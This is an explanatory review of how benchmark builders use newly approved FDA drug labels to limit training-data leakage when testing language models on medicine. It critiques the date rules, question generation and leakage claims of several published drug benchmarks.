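# Using newly approved drugs to limit training-data leakage in language-model benchmarks

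## What leakage is, and what a newly approved drug offers a benchmark

A language-model benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, used to measure what a model can do. The score loses its meaning if the model's training text already contained the answers. Researchers call this contamination or leakage. In the broad sense, leakage covers any way that information answering a test question reached the model before the test.

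One way to limit leakage is to write the questions from documents created after the model's training data ended. In medicine, the official labels of drugs newly approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a steady source of such documents. How much they help depends on what might have leaked and on how much about the drug was public before its label appeared.

### How a model comes to have read the test

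During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a language model processes trillions of words and word fragments, most of them from the web. Benchmark builders usually publish their questions on the web so that others can check and reuse them, and the crawlers that gather training text collect those questions as well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, consider some overlap between training text and benchmarks unavoidable for this reason.

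The documented cases of leakage are fairly old by now. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) lists several. The test questions of a number of benchmarks were in C4, a web corpus on which developers trained several models. A bug in a filtering script let benchmarks into GPT-3's training data. So much of the BIG-bench test got into the training data of a later OpenAI model that the company gave up evaluating the model on it. The paper also describes leakage at two later stages. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on smaller collections of examples, some of which come from other models that had seen the tests. After release, researchers type test questions into a commercial chatbot, and the company may then train on them.

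Developers do filter benchmark questions out of their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes a search of all the training data for any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurs in a benchmark question. The developers then deleted the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. Matches made up at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data. But the developers concede that such a search misses paraphrased or translated questions, which is a serious gap. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4. Outsiders usually cannot run even this imperfect search, because many developers keep their training data secret.

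### Item, source and fact leakage

In 2024 the FDA approved tovorafenib, a drug for a type of brain tumor in children. *A year in pharmacology*, a review of that year's new drugs, reports that the approval covers patients from the age of 6 months (Aksoyalp, Kayki-Mutlu and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a benchmark asks for the youngest age at which the label allows the drug. A model could have been exposed to the answer before the test in quite different ways.

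Item leakage means that a benchmark question, or a close copy of it, was in the training data. This can happen when someone uploads the benchmark file to a code repository or discusses the question on a forum. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly new benchmarks spread through repositories, forums and derivative datasets. A builder can prevent item leakage for as long as the questions stay private.

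Source leakage means that the document a question is based on was in the training data. In this example, the training data did not include the question, but it did include the tovorafenib label, with the sentence that gives the age. Keeping the questions private does not prevent this. Angulo and colleagues call a private benchmark built on public evidence contaminated from its creation. They regard the problem as endemic to expert fields such as law and clinical genomics, where someone has to publish the facts before anyone can test a model on them.

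Fact leakage means that the answer was in the training data in some other document. A company must test a drug in people before the FDA will consider it, so a trial report or registry entry that gave the minimum age for enrollment could have put the same "6 months" on the web before the label existed. The nearest category in Angulo and colleagues' scheme, temporal leakage, is narrower because it concerns training data that runs past the event that settled the question. With a drug, the fact may be on record before the regulator has decided anything. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes the general point that what matters is whether the model has seen enough related information to point to the right answer.

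When a question asks for one number and the drug's label states that number, a model that has memorized the label has about the same advantage as one that has memorized the answer key. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) ranks contamination by severity, with complete questions and answers as the most severe kind and material from the same source or topic as the least severe, though the hardest to detect. That ranking makes sense for a test of translation or coding, but it fits drug questions poorly because the source material can contain the exact answer.

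Guessability is how often a model can answer correctly without any knowledge of the drug. It is separate from leakage but also raises scores. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options gets one in four right on average. A drug's name can also help. The ending "-rafenib" marks drugs that block RAF kinases, a family of enzymes, so a model that had no training data on tovorafenib could still make a good guess at its target, but it would have much more trouble guessing that the drug is approved for patients as young as 6 months.

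### Cutoffs, and testing with or without the label

Developers commonly announce a stated cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. It can fall well before the model's release. *ResearchBench* (2025), a test of scientific discovery, lists October 2023 as the cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-4o and May 2024 as its release. Some models have no official cutoff date. A model's knowledge also doesn't end abruptly at the stated cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy declines gradually for more recent medical knowledge, so the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model shows knowledge of a given kind of source, may differ from the stated one.

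To interpret any score, a reader also needs to know what the model was given. In closed-book testing, the model answers from the question alone, with no label, search or tools. In open-book testing, it receives the label or can retrieve it. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models both ways on questions from 700 drug labels, not restricted to new drugs. On questions that draw on a single section of the label, average accuracy was 22% closed-book and 53% with the whole label. It rose to about 80% when the models received only the passage that held the answer, so a large part of the difficulty was finding the right passage in a long document.

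Xiong and colleagues use the closed-book score to test for contamination, and they take the low scores as a sign that models have not absorbed the labels. That seems right on the whole, but 22% is still substantial when the answers are free text and hard to guess. On questions that combine two sections, giving models the whole label raised the average only from 34% to 40%. An open-book score can therefore include many answers that the models could have produced without the label.

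### Questions newer than the training data

Earlier defenses tried to keep benchmark questions out of training data without changing the questions. Chen and colleagues describe the main ones. Builders plant a unique marker string in the benchmark file so that developers can find the file and remove it from their training data, encrypt the file, or publish the questions without the answers. The marker works only if developers look for it, and withholding the answers makes it hard for anyone else to check the benchmark.

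Around 2024 several groups tried to limit leakage by using newer questions instead. Chen and colleagues name LiveBench, which covers several subjects, and LiveCodeBench, which covers programming. Both keep adding new questions as models' training data becomes more recent. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automated the process by building questions from real-world knowledge that had changed after a model's cutoff, and included questions about pre-cutoff knowledge for comparison.

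Such before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret. *CGBench* (2025), a benchmark in clinical genetics, splits its items at November 2024, the latest stated cutoff among its models. On one task, GPT-4o's precision fell from 0.39 on the older items to 0.27 (±0.11) on the newer ones. Leakage could explain the drop, but the newer items may simply have been harder. The split also falls thirteen months after GPT-4o's own stated cutoff, so some of the "older" items may have been new to it too. *ResearchBench* reports very similar scores on papers from after July 2024 and on all its 2024 papers, and takes this as evidence that there was no contamination. For GPT-4o, however, both sets postdate the stated cutoff, so little difference would be expected in any case.

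A good programmer can solve a programming problem published yesterday, but nobody can work out from general medical knowledge that a drug approved yesterday is for patients from 6 months of age. If nothing has leaked, a closed-book model should do no better on such a question than guessing allows, so its score measures leakage and guessability more than skill. To test whether a model can read a label and apply it, the benchmark's builder has to supply the label or let the model find it.

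### What approval is, and what a label contains

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and in animals, then in people. It sends the results and a proposed label to the FDA, where a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists reviews them. The agency does not normally test the drug itself. It approves the drug if the benefits outweigh the known risks for the intended patients. According to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the agency generally expects two well-designed trials, or one convincing trial where the disease is rare. The review is meant to take about ten months, or six for drugs with priority. By approval, the main evidence has therefore existed for some time, which makes fact leakage the kind that is hard to eliminate.

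The label, formally the prescribing information, is the document that tells health professionals how to use the drug. It reflects the FDA's own finding on safety and effectiveness, according to FDA's *Prescribing Information Resources*, and every new prescription drug approved since June 2001 must have one in the same format. The label opens with a one-look summary called Highlights and a table of contents. A boxed warning follows if the drug needs one, and then come 17 numbered sections, whose order is fixed by eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* products:

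| Section | Heading | What a question could ask about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indications and Usage | The disease and the patients |
| 2 | Dosage and Administration | How much, how often, by what route |
| 3 | Dosage Forms and Strengths | Tablets, vials and their strengths |
| 4 | Contraindications | Who must not take the drug |
| 5 | Warnings and Precautions | Serious risks and how to manage them |
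| 6 | Adverse Reactions | Side effects and their frequency |
| 7 | Drug Interactions | Effects of other drugs taken alongside |
| 8 | Use in Specific Populations | Pregnancy, lactation, children, older people |
| 9 | Drug Abuse and Dependence | Controlled status, abuse, dependence |
| 10 | Overdosage | Signs and treatment of an overdose |
| 11 | Description | Chemistry and ingredients |
| 12 | Clinical Pharmacology | How the drug acts, and what the body does with it |
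| 13 | Nonclinical Toxicology | Findings in animals, such as cancer or infertility |
| 14 | Clinical Studies | The trials behind the approval |
| 15 | References | Cited literature |
| 16 | How Supplied/Storage and Handling | Packaging and storage |
| 17 | Patient Counseling Information | What to tell the patient |

Companies leave out sections that clearly do not apply. The age limit for tovorafenib belongs in section 1, and section 8.4 covers use in children, so the same fact can appear in more than one place. openFDA (2014), the agency's open-data service, estimates that labels can reach 20,000 words or more.

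### Where to find labels

Companies submit their labels in a common markup format, Structured Product Labeling, and several free databases use these submissions. DailyMed, from the National Library of Medicine, shows each label as a web page and offers it as a PDF or XML file. openFDA provides the same material for use by software, divided into sections and updated weekly. Most of its records date from June 2009 onward. FDALabel lets users search for words within a chosen section, and in June 2026 it held 59,274 labels for human prescription drugs and biological products.

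In all of these sources, the label text is the latest that the company submitted, and the National Library of Medicine's *DailyMed Overview* warns that it may not match the latest text that the FDA approved. The FDA adds that a label in FDALabel can include a strengthened warning still under review, and that FDALabel's marketing dates do not always show when a product first went on sale. Both the library and the FDA refer readers to Drugs@FDA for the approved text. That database also holds approval letters and reviews for most products approved since 1998.

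### Why builders choose new drugs, and what they claim

A new drug's approval has a date, which a benchmark builder can compare with a model's stated cutoff. The drug's label provides answers backed by a regulator, which leaves less room to dispute the answer key. Because labels have fixed sections, builders can write questions systematically. *TxAgent* (2025), which introduced a drug benchmark called DrugPC, sorts the sections into 11 groups of questions. Aksoyalp and colleagues count about 50 new drugs a year, so builders can keep adding new material.

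The approval date shows only roughly how new the information about a drug is. Companies must update a label when new information makes it inaccurate, so a sentence in the current version may be newer than the approval. A drug that is new in the United States may also be older elsewhere. The FDA approved lazertinib, a lung cancer drug, in 2024, but South Korea had approved it in 2021.

Some benchmark builders choose new drugs for reasons other than leakage. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) included recent drugs because clinicians constantly have to deal with them. Builders who do cite leakage make modest claims about it. *TxAgent* describes the choice of drugs approved in 2024 as "reducing the likelihood that the LLMs have been exposed" to the information, but does not show that they had not been exposed.

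Using a newly approved drug reduces the risk of leakage but does not eliminate it. If a model's training data really ends before the approval, it cannot include the approved label or questions later written from that label, but it may include the trial report. The protection also depends on how recent the model's training data is. A drug approved in 2024 is no longer new for a model whose training data extends into 2026, and that data may also include the benchmark about the drug. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a set of recommendations for benchmark builders, advises them to investigate whether their source materials, or similar data, already appear in common training corpora. For a drug, that means checking the label and everything the company and its investigators published before approval.

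## How existing benchmarks drew questions from new drugs

Benchmark builders have used at least three kinds of date to decide what counts as new. For ClinicBench, published in 2024, Liu and colleagues used the date a drug appeared in an online database. *TxAgent* used the year of FDA approval for its main test, DrugPC. BioPulse-QA, from 2026, used the label's publication date, regardless of the drug's age. In all three projects, an OpenAI model wrote most of the questions and people then reviewed them, but the designs differ considerably in how many questions they ask per drug and how well the date protects against leakage.

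### Drugs newly listed in a database

ClinicBench combines 17 test sets, most of them on medical exams, clinical paperwork and the analysis of medical text. Two cover what Liu and colleagues call emerging drugs.

Liu and colleagues built the pharmacology set from 213 drugs that DrugBank, an online reference database, had released between October 2023 and April 2024. GPT-4 generated one question and answer per drug, and experts reviewed the results. Liu and colleagues do not report how many experts took part or what criteria they used. The set has 213 questions, one for each drug, so the experts probably corrected weak questions instead of removing them. A model being tested must pick one of four options for each question.

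Besides FDA-approved drugs, DrugBank lists drugs that are still in trials and drugs that only other countries have approved. The FDA approves about 50 novel drugs a year, so most of the 213 drugs that DrugBank released in this seven-month window can't have been new FDA approvals. An entry's date shows when DrugBank's staff added it, and they need published information to write one, so a drug added in late 2023 may have been in the scientific literature for years. The entry date is therefore a weaker cutoff than the FDA approval date, because a question about a newly added drug may not draw on any new document.

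The other set has 200 yes-or-no items about a single product, the 2023–2024 formula of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Liu and colleagues randomly chose 100 drugs with a known interaction with the vaccine and 100 without one from Drugs.com, a drug-information website. The prompt gives a short introduction to the vaccine, and the model has to judge whether each drug can make the vaccine less effective. Nobody has to write individual questions, because every item uses the same question with a different drug and the website supplies the answer.

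Much of this second set may not be new. The 2023–2024 formula updated a vaccine that was already in wide use. Drugs that suppress the immune system tend to make vaccines of all kinds less effective, so a model could get many items right from pharmacology that was in textbooks long before 2023. The set may be a reasonable test of whether a model can apply that knowledge, but a correct answer is poor evidence of what the model had read.

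Liu and colleagues also used some of the test items to choose their prompts. For each new clinical task, they wrote three prompts, tried them on 100 randomly chosen items with three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, and kept the one that worked best. In sets of 213 and 200 items, that is about half the test. Choosing among three prompts can't have inflated the scores by much, but a benchmark builder with so few questions would do better to try prompts on separate questions.

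### The same questions under new names

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis*, introduced DrugGPT, a system in which three language models work together and draw on medical databases. They tested it on 11 datasets, including two about new drugs, DrugBank-QA and COVID-Moderna.

DrugBank-QA and COVID-Moderna are almost certainly the two ClinicBench sets. DrugBank-QA has 213 four-option questions on 213 drugs that DrugBank released in the same seven months, and COVID-Moderna has the same 100 interacting and 100 non-interacting drugs. Zhou and colleagues cite the 2024 benchmark as the source of the datasets, and the two papers share five authors. Both papers also report the same scores, to the decimal, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the vaccine items. A review of how models handle new drugs should therefore count these results once.

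The 2024 paper justified its questions by clinical need, whereas Zhou and colleagues presented the same questions as a way to avoid data leakage. They note that the training data of GPT-4 and ChatGPT ran up to September 2021, so drugs released from October 2023 onward can test these models "without potential data leakage". The two-year gap is ample for those two models, although some of the drugs may have been in the literature before September 2021. The argument is weaker for the vaccine set. Zhou and colleagues say that the interactions "were identified in 2023", which may be true of the listing for the new formula but is hardly true of the pharmacology behind it.

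The vaccine set has a further problem when the system under test is DrugGPT itself. The answers to the vaccine questions come from Drugs.com, which is one of the databases DrugGPT consults. DrugGPT may therefore be able to look up the page that served as the answer key, while GPT-4 answers closed-book. A comparison between the two then shows the value of access to the right website, which has little to do with leakage from training data.

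Zhou and colleagues balanced the test sets so that each option is correct equally often, or nearly so, since 213 questions can't be divided evenly among four options. This is worth copying because a model that tends to choose option B, for example, then gains little or nothing from the habit.

### A year of FDA approvals

*TxAgent* describes a language model that answers questions about drugs and treatments using 211 software tools, including some that retrieve FDA labels. Its developers built it on Llama 3.1, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, and tested it on drugs that the FDA approved in 2024. Because they generated their fine-tuning data from FDA labels, they also removed every drug approved after 2023 from that data. Otherwise, fine-tuning would have introduced source leakage even though the base model's cutoff preceded the approvals.

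DrugPC, short for Drug Prescribing Card, contains 3,168 questions. The developers sorted label sections into 11 groups, which they call tasks, and gave GPT-4o the relevant text for each group. GPT-4o wrote the questions, along with the answer options, correct answer and an explanation for each. Most questions have four options, and some have two or five.

GPT-4o also did the first round of checking, with a separate prompt for each of three checks:

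- whether the information in the question came from the supplied text;
- whether that text was enough to answer the question;
- whether the explanation made sense.

A question that failed any check was discarded. Human reviewers then refined the remaining questions and answers and removed material that wasn't biomedical, such as questions about a drug's manufacturer.

All three automatic checks test how well a question fits its source. They catch invented facts and unanswerable questions, which are common faults in machine-written tests. But nothing in this procedure selects for questions that need the label. A question that any pharmacist could answer without having heard of the drug would pass all three checks, as long as the label also contained the answer.

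Three tasks make up half of the benchmark: pharmacology (565 questions), warnings and safety (515), and dosage and administration (507). The smallest tasks are drug ingredients (83) and dependence and abuse (53). The mix affects the risk of leakage because some of the information in a label becomes public earlier than the rest. The 146 questions on clinical studies concern trials that the company may have published before approval, whereas the 203 on storage and supply are more likely to concern details that first became public with the label.

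DrugPC also has far more questions per drug than ClinicBench. If its drugs were just the 50 or so novel drugs of 2024, it has about 60 questions on each. That many questions cover each label well, but they are not independent, because one detailed article about a drug in a model's training data could help the model answer dozens of them. ClinicBench has one question per drug, so a single leaked document has little effect on the overall score, but the benchmark covers only one fact about each drug.

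### Changing the name of the drug

DrugPC has three variants, which differ from it in how the questions refer to drugs. BrandPC uses brand names and GenericPC uses generic names, so Kisunla in BrandPC is donanemab in GenericPC. Both keep all 3,168 questions, but leave unchanged those that mention no drug or that ask for a drug's generic name given its brand name, or the reverse.

*TxAgent* uses this pair of variants to test whether a model answers consistently. They might also help in studying leakage, although *TxAgent* doesn't use them that way. Reports from before approval usually call a drug by its generic name or a company code, since the brand name tends to become public late. A model that does clearly better with generic names may therefore have learned about the drug from trial reports. This would only be weak evidence, because generic names can also make the answer easier to guess.

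DescriptionPC replaces the drug's name with a description of its uses, mechanism and interactions, and of the patients who must not take it. The developers manually discarded the questions that this made unanswerable, which left 626, or one in five. A model must first name a drug that fits the description, then use that name to answer the multiple-choice question. If the name is wrong, the item counts as wrong even if the model chose the right option. Several drugs can fit one description, so any of them counts as a correct name.

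The variant uses two-step scoring because a model can often work out the right option from the description without knowing which drug it refers to. This is a sensible way to handle guessable questions, but it makes the variant harder to use with drugs that are new to the model. A closed-book model that had never seen a drug could not name it, so its score would depend on leakage in the first step and on a mixture of knowledge and guessing in the second.

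TreatmentPC is a separate set of 456 questions about choosing a treatment for a particular patient. The developers identified the diseases treated by drugs approved in 2024 and gathered all the available treatments for each disease. They then used the FDA documents to compare who can take each drug, what its warnings are, and which other medicines interfere with it. GPT-4o wrote questions in which every option treats the disease but only one suits the patient, who may, for example, be pregnant or already taking another medicine.

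This is closer to what a doctor does than recalling a fact from a label. But the new drug becomes one option among several, and the right answer can be an older drug. In one sample question in the paper, the answer is ramipril, a long-established heart drug. A model can sometimes answer such a question by knowing the older drugs well, so the 2024 approval date only partly protects against leakage.

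### Labels with a recent publication date

Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026) built *BioPulse-QA* from 58 drug labels from DailyMed, 50 records from the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and 54 clinical guidelines. They accepted documents published between January 1, 2024 and February 1, 2025, because they put the training cutoff of the four models they tested at December 2023.

This rule has a major weakness for labels because DailyMed shows the latest version of each one. A label dated 2024 can therefore belong to an old drug, as with the paper's example of Iclusig, and most of its text may have been online for years. The rule ensures that the current version of the label is new, but the answers taken from it may still be old.

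Bhattarai and colleagues downloaded the labels, split them into sections and kept the medically important ones, such as dosage, warnings and adverse reactions. This also kept the text short enough for the models. GPT-4o then generated questions, and a clinical expert removed the vague or irrelevant ones. GPT-4o wrote the answers using a separate prompt.

Each label has 16 questions, for a total of 928, but only six of the 16 are originals. Four of the originals ask for something the label states directly, and two require the model to combine information or draw an inference. The other ten questions are altered versions of the originals. Six reword the question, abbreviate medical terms or add typing errors, and four change the patient's age or gender. The 928 label questions therefore come from 348 originals, and the effective size of the test is closer to 348.

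The questions seem to follow the same template for every label. One reads "What is the maximum starting dose recommended for this drug?" and does not name the drug. Nobody could answer that without the label, so the models receive its text along with the question. Leakage matters less in an open-book test like this, because a model that has memorized the label has only a modest advantage over one that reads it carefully. The questions would need to name the drugs before they could be used in a closed-book test.

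Two co-authors checked the answers that came directly from the documents, and two experts with clinical training reviewed the questions that required clinical expertise. It is unclear how much they checked. According to an overview of the method, experts reviewed "a subset" of the questions and answers, but according to other passages, they reviewed all of them. GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the answers, so if any items went unreviewed, no person judged whether they were sound.

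The paper is also inconsistent about dates. Its abstract states that all four models came out before the benchmark documents, but GPT-4o, one of the four, came out in May 2024, more than four months into the window. The claim about the December 2023 cutoff is more relevant.

### New to the system, or new to the language model

Some drug benchmarks hold back certain drugs for a different reason. *ColdDDI* (2026) tests how well a system predicts interactions between two drugs it has not been trained on. In one experiment, the training set contains pairs of drugs that the FDA approved before a cutoff year, and the test set contains pairs in which both drugs were approved later. The experiment uses 680 drugs with known approval years and sets the cutoff at 1985, 1995, 2005 and 2010.

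A drug from 2012 is new to a predictor trained only on older drugs, but people have written about it online for over a decade, so a language model pre-trained on the web has already been exposed to it. *ColdDDI* considers whether such exposure could explain its results. If it did, older drugs should be easier because there is more text about them, but they were harder. This is only weak evidence against an effect of pre-training, since a later dividing year also leaves more drugs to train on, which could itself make the newer drugs easier.

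Zhou and colleagues similarly held out chemical classes. They collected 339 drugs from DrugBank, trained DrugGPT on all classes but one, such as organic acids, and tested it on the remaining class. This shows whether DrugGPT can handle an unfamiliar type of drug, but it doesn't prevent leakage in GPT-4, the model they compared it with, because nobody had removed organic acids from GPT-4's training data. "Unseen drugs" in a paper can therefore mean drugs held out of the system's own training or drugs newer than the language model's cutoff, and only the latter addresses leakage from pre-training.

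### Question writers, public files and claims

In each of these projects, the model that wrote the questions was also tested on them. GPT-4 wrote the pharmacology questions for ClinicBench, and GPT-4o wrote those for DrugPC and BioPulse-QA. A model may find its own phrasing and wrong options easier to handle than another model would. This isn't leakage in the usual sense, since a model does not remember a question it wrote in an earlier session. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and rely on expert review to limit it. A benchmark builder could avoid most of the problem by using a question writer that isn't being tested.

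Liu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Bhattarai and colleagues all released their data publicly, so their questions could end up in the training data of any later model (item leakage).

The confidence of the claims about leakage has little to do with the strength of the study designs. Zhou and colleagues make the boldest claim, which they base on a database's release dates. Bhattarai and colleagues are the most cautious, although they gave the models the drug label during the test.

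| Paper | Source and date rule | Size | Question writer | Human review | Claim about leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (ClinicBench) | DrugBank releases, October 2023 to April 2024; Drugs.com interactions for the 2023–2024 Moderna vaccine | 213 drugs with one question each; 200 vaccine items | GPT-4; fixed question for the vaccine | Experts reviewed the pharmacology questions | None; new drugs "frequently emerge in real-world clinical practice" |
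| Zhou and colleagues (DrugGPT) | Apparently the same two sets | 213 questions; 200 vaccine items | As in ClinicBench | As in ClinicBench | "without potential data leakage" |
| *TxAgent* (DrugPC and variants) | FDA documents for drugs approved in 2024 | DrugPC, BrandPC and GenericPC 3,168 each; DescriptionPC 626; TreatmentPC 456 | GPT-4o | People reviewed and refined DrugPC's questions and answers | "to minimize the risk of information leakage from LLMs" |
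| Bhattarai and colleagues (BioPulse-QA) | DailyMed labels published January 1, 2024 to February 1, 2025 | 58 labels with 16 questions each | GPT-4o, which also wrote the answers | Experts reviewed either a subset or all; the paper gives both versions | "it is not possible to fully eliminate the risk of data contamination" |

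## Setting the date line and selecting the drugs

Before writing any questions, a benchmark builder has to choose a date line, and only drugs the FDA approved after that day count as new. The builder sets the line according to the models under test, then checks each drug's approval date against it. Because a drug can have several dates on record, the builder also has to look up the right one. A mistake in either the line or a drug's date lets old answers into a benchmark that its users believe to be new.

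### The model with the latest cutoff sets the line

All the models in a comparison answer the same questions, so the drugs have to be new to all of them. Suppose one model's training data ends in October 2023 and another's in June 2024, and the benchmark uses drugs approved from January 2024 onward. The older model's training data can't include any of the drugs' labels, but the newer model's may include half a year's worth. If the newer model scores higher, nobody can tell whether it is more capable or was just trained on some of the labels. The error is easy to overlook because it favors the newer model, which most people expect to score higher anyway.

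A date line that is right for one model can easily end up applied to others. *TxAgent* uses drugs approved in 2024, which suits Llama 3.1, the model the system runs on. But it also reports TreatmentPC results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) gives DeepSeek-V3's release date as December 26, 2024, by which time the FDA had approved almost all of that year's drugs. The training data must have ended earlier, but *TxAgent* gives a cutoff only for Llama 3.1. A win for DeepSeek-R1 would have been hard to interpret, since any leakage would have helped it, but TxAgent beat it by 7.5 points on open-ended questions, so the paper's conclusion probably holds.

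### Why the line needs a margin

A model's stated cutoff usually applies to its pre-training data. Developers then fine-tune the model, often on newer text, some of which comes from newer models. For example, *TxAgent* includes results for a version of Llama 3.1 that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The pre-training cutoff for that version is December 2023, but DeepSeek-R1 appeared about a year later.

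Medical models raise the same problem. PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, two of the models Vladika and colleagues tested, are general models with further training on biomedical papers, where trial results for new drugs usually appear. For such a model, the date of the newest paper in the added training data matters more than the cutoff of the original general model.

Companies can also change a hosted model without renaming it. In January 2025, OpenAI moved the training cutoff of GPT-4o in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024, according to its release notes. A provider could make a smaller change without announcing it, so nobody can tie a score from an undated chatbot to a particular cutoff. A benchmark builder can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version, as Vladika and colleagues did when they tested the August 6, 2024 version of GPT-4o.

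The margin has no agreed length. Three months after the latest stated cutoff would allow for vague dates and some newer fine-tuning data, but that figure is a judgment. The release date is a firmer limit, because a downloadable model file cannot have been trained on text written after its release. The same is true of a dated version of a hosted model if the provider does not change it. When a developer gives no cutoff or does not describe the later training, the builder should use the release date.

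Setting the date line at a model's release instead of its stated training cutoff can exclude many drugs. GPT-4o came out seven months after its stated cutoff of October 2023, and at 50 novel drugs a year, about 30 would be approved in that time.

### Medical knowledge thins out before the cutoff

A model's accuracy may not drop suddenly for sources newer than its stated cutoff, so a builder may be unable to check the cutoff by plotting accuracy against the age of the source. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* contains such a plot for clinical guidelines. Its benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions on recommendations that a medical society changed in a later version of a guideline. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The current guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, so they fall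 on both sides of the models' cutoffs. Accuracy fell in roughly a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no break at the cutoff.

Vladika and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of 16,501 questions. They took the questions from Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. Each review pools the available studies on a medical question, and a model has to judge from memory whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The five models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues put the cutoffs of all their models in 2023, so a cutoff could explain low scores for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2017 to 2022.

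The likely reason is that older findings have had longer to spread. This is a conjecture for TempoMed-Bench, but Vladika and colleagues could check it for one model, OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They searched the data for every review's title and found that mentions fell almost steadily with the year of publication. The recent reviews were in the data, but far fewer other documents mentioned them. The newer questions may also have been harder, and neither paper adjusts for that.

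Similarly, the training data may contain only one or two copies of a label that appeared two months before a model's cutoff, or none, and the model may answer as if the drug were new. The effective cutoff for labels is therefore probably earlier than the stated one. The benchmark should still exclude drugs approved shortly before the stated cutoff, because the decline is an average, and text about a much-discussed drug, such as a new treatment for Alzheimer's disease, can spread across the web within days.

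Because the decline is gradual, scores at the cutoff are still above the level of guessing. Fact leakage is one likely reason, since the trials behind a new recommendation, like those behind a new drug, can predate it by years.

Asking the model for its knowledge cutoff is no better. In another experiment on the same guidelines, the researchers showed models a statement from the old or the new version and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether it matched the most recent guideline as of that year. Correct answers would change in the year of the update. GPT-5's answers did so in under 4% of cases and followed no recognizable pattern in 78%. If a model is this poor at dating a change in medicine, a benchmark builder has little reason to trust the cutoff it reports.

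### The dates in BioPulse-QA

For BioPulse-QA, Bhattarai and colleagues accepted documents from January 1, 2024, the day after the cutoff they give for all four models, so they left no margin. The developers' own dates reveal a larger problem:

| Model | First release | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | December 2023 |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full version) | October 2023 |
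| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 (experimental), February 2025 (general) | Mid-2024 |

The December 2023 cutoff is correct for Llama 3.1 and slightly later than necessary for the two OpenAI models. It is wrong for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose training data may include documents from nearly half of the 13-month window. The abstract's claim that the models came out before the documents is wrong for all four models, since each was released during the window.

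The error about the cutoff matters more than the other, but there is little sign that it affected the results. On drug labels, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score (here, a measure of overlap with the reference answer) of 0.90, and o1 scored 0.92 even though its training data ended earlier. The test was also open-book, so memorized training data would have helped little.

The same mistake would have been serious in a closed-book test. With a three-month margin, the date line for these four models would fall in the autumn of 2024, leaving only the last few months of documents. Dropping Gemini 2.0 Flash from the comparison would restore most of the excluded documents.

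### Approval, revision and entry dates

Of the dates attached to a drug, only the date of the active ingredient's first FDA approval shows that no earlier US label for it existed. The FDA approves the first label together with the drug. The company later revises the label to add a use, a warning or a storage instruction, and each version has its own revision date. Databases add other dates, such as when an editor created the entry.

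If a builder goes by the label's date instead, the benchmark can include answers that were public long before. Two of the example questions in BioPulse-QA come from the label of Iclusig (ponatinib), a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in December 2012. The label probably fell inside the window because the agency approved an additional use in March 2024, together with chemotherapy in newly diagnosed patients. One question asks for the maximum starting dose, and the answer is 45 mg once daily. The 2012 label gives the same starting dose, so the answer had been public for more than eleven years.

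Generic drugs cause a similar problem on a larger scale. A generic's label must use essentially the same text as the original brand's label, but it has a new date. Searching DailyMed for labels published in a given year therefore returns a lot of old text.

A builder can still use a revised label by comparing it with the previous version and writing questions only from the sentences that changed. For Iclusig, the new use has a starting dose of 30 mg, which would have made a better question. Such questions also show when a model is relying on the old text. Vladika and colleagues collected 512 questions on which a later Cochrane review had reversed or altered the verdict, and the eight models they tested gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time. However, comparing versions takes work, and each revised label yields only a few questions.

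Entry dates, such as the DrugBank dates behind ClinicBench, are the weakest of the three.

### Approvals that are not new drugs

FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025* defines novel drugs as those "never before approved or marketed in the U.S." The agency also approves many products each year that have a recent date and often a new name, but an old active ingredient:

| Kind of approval | What is new | Example |
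|---|---|---|
| Novel drug | At least one active ingredient, as a rule | Journavx (suzetrigine), 2025 |
| New formulation | The form in which patients take it | Katerzia (amlodipine as a liquid), 2019 |
| New combination | The pairing of known ingredients | Caduet (amlodipine and atorvastatin), 2004 |
| New brand | The name and the company | Zituvio (sitagliptin), 2023 |
| Biosimilar | The manufacturer of a near-copy of a biological drug | Pavblu (aflibercept), 2024 |
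| New use | The disease or the patients | Iclusig with chemotherapy, 2024 |
| Yearly vaccine formula | The virus strain | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, 2023–2024 |

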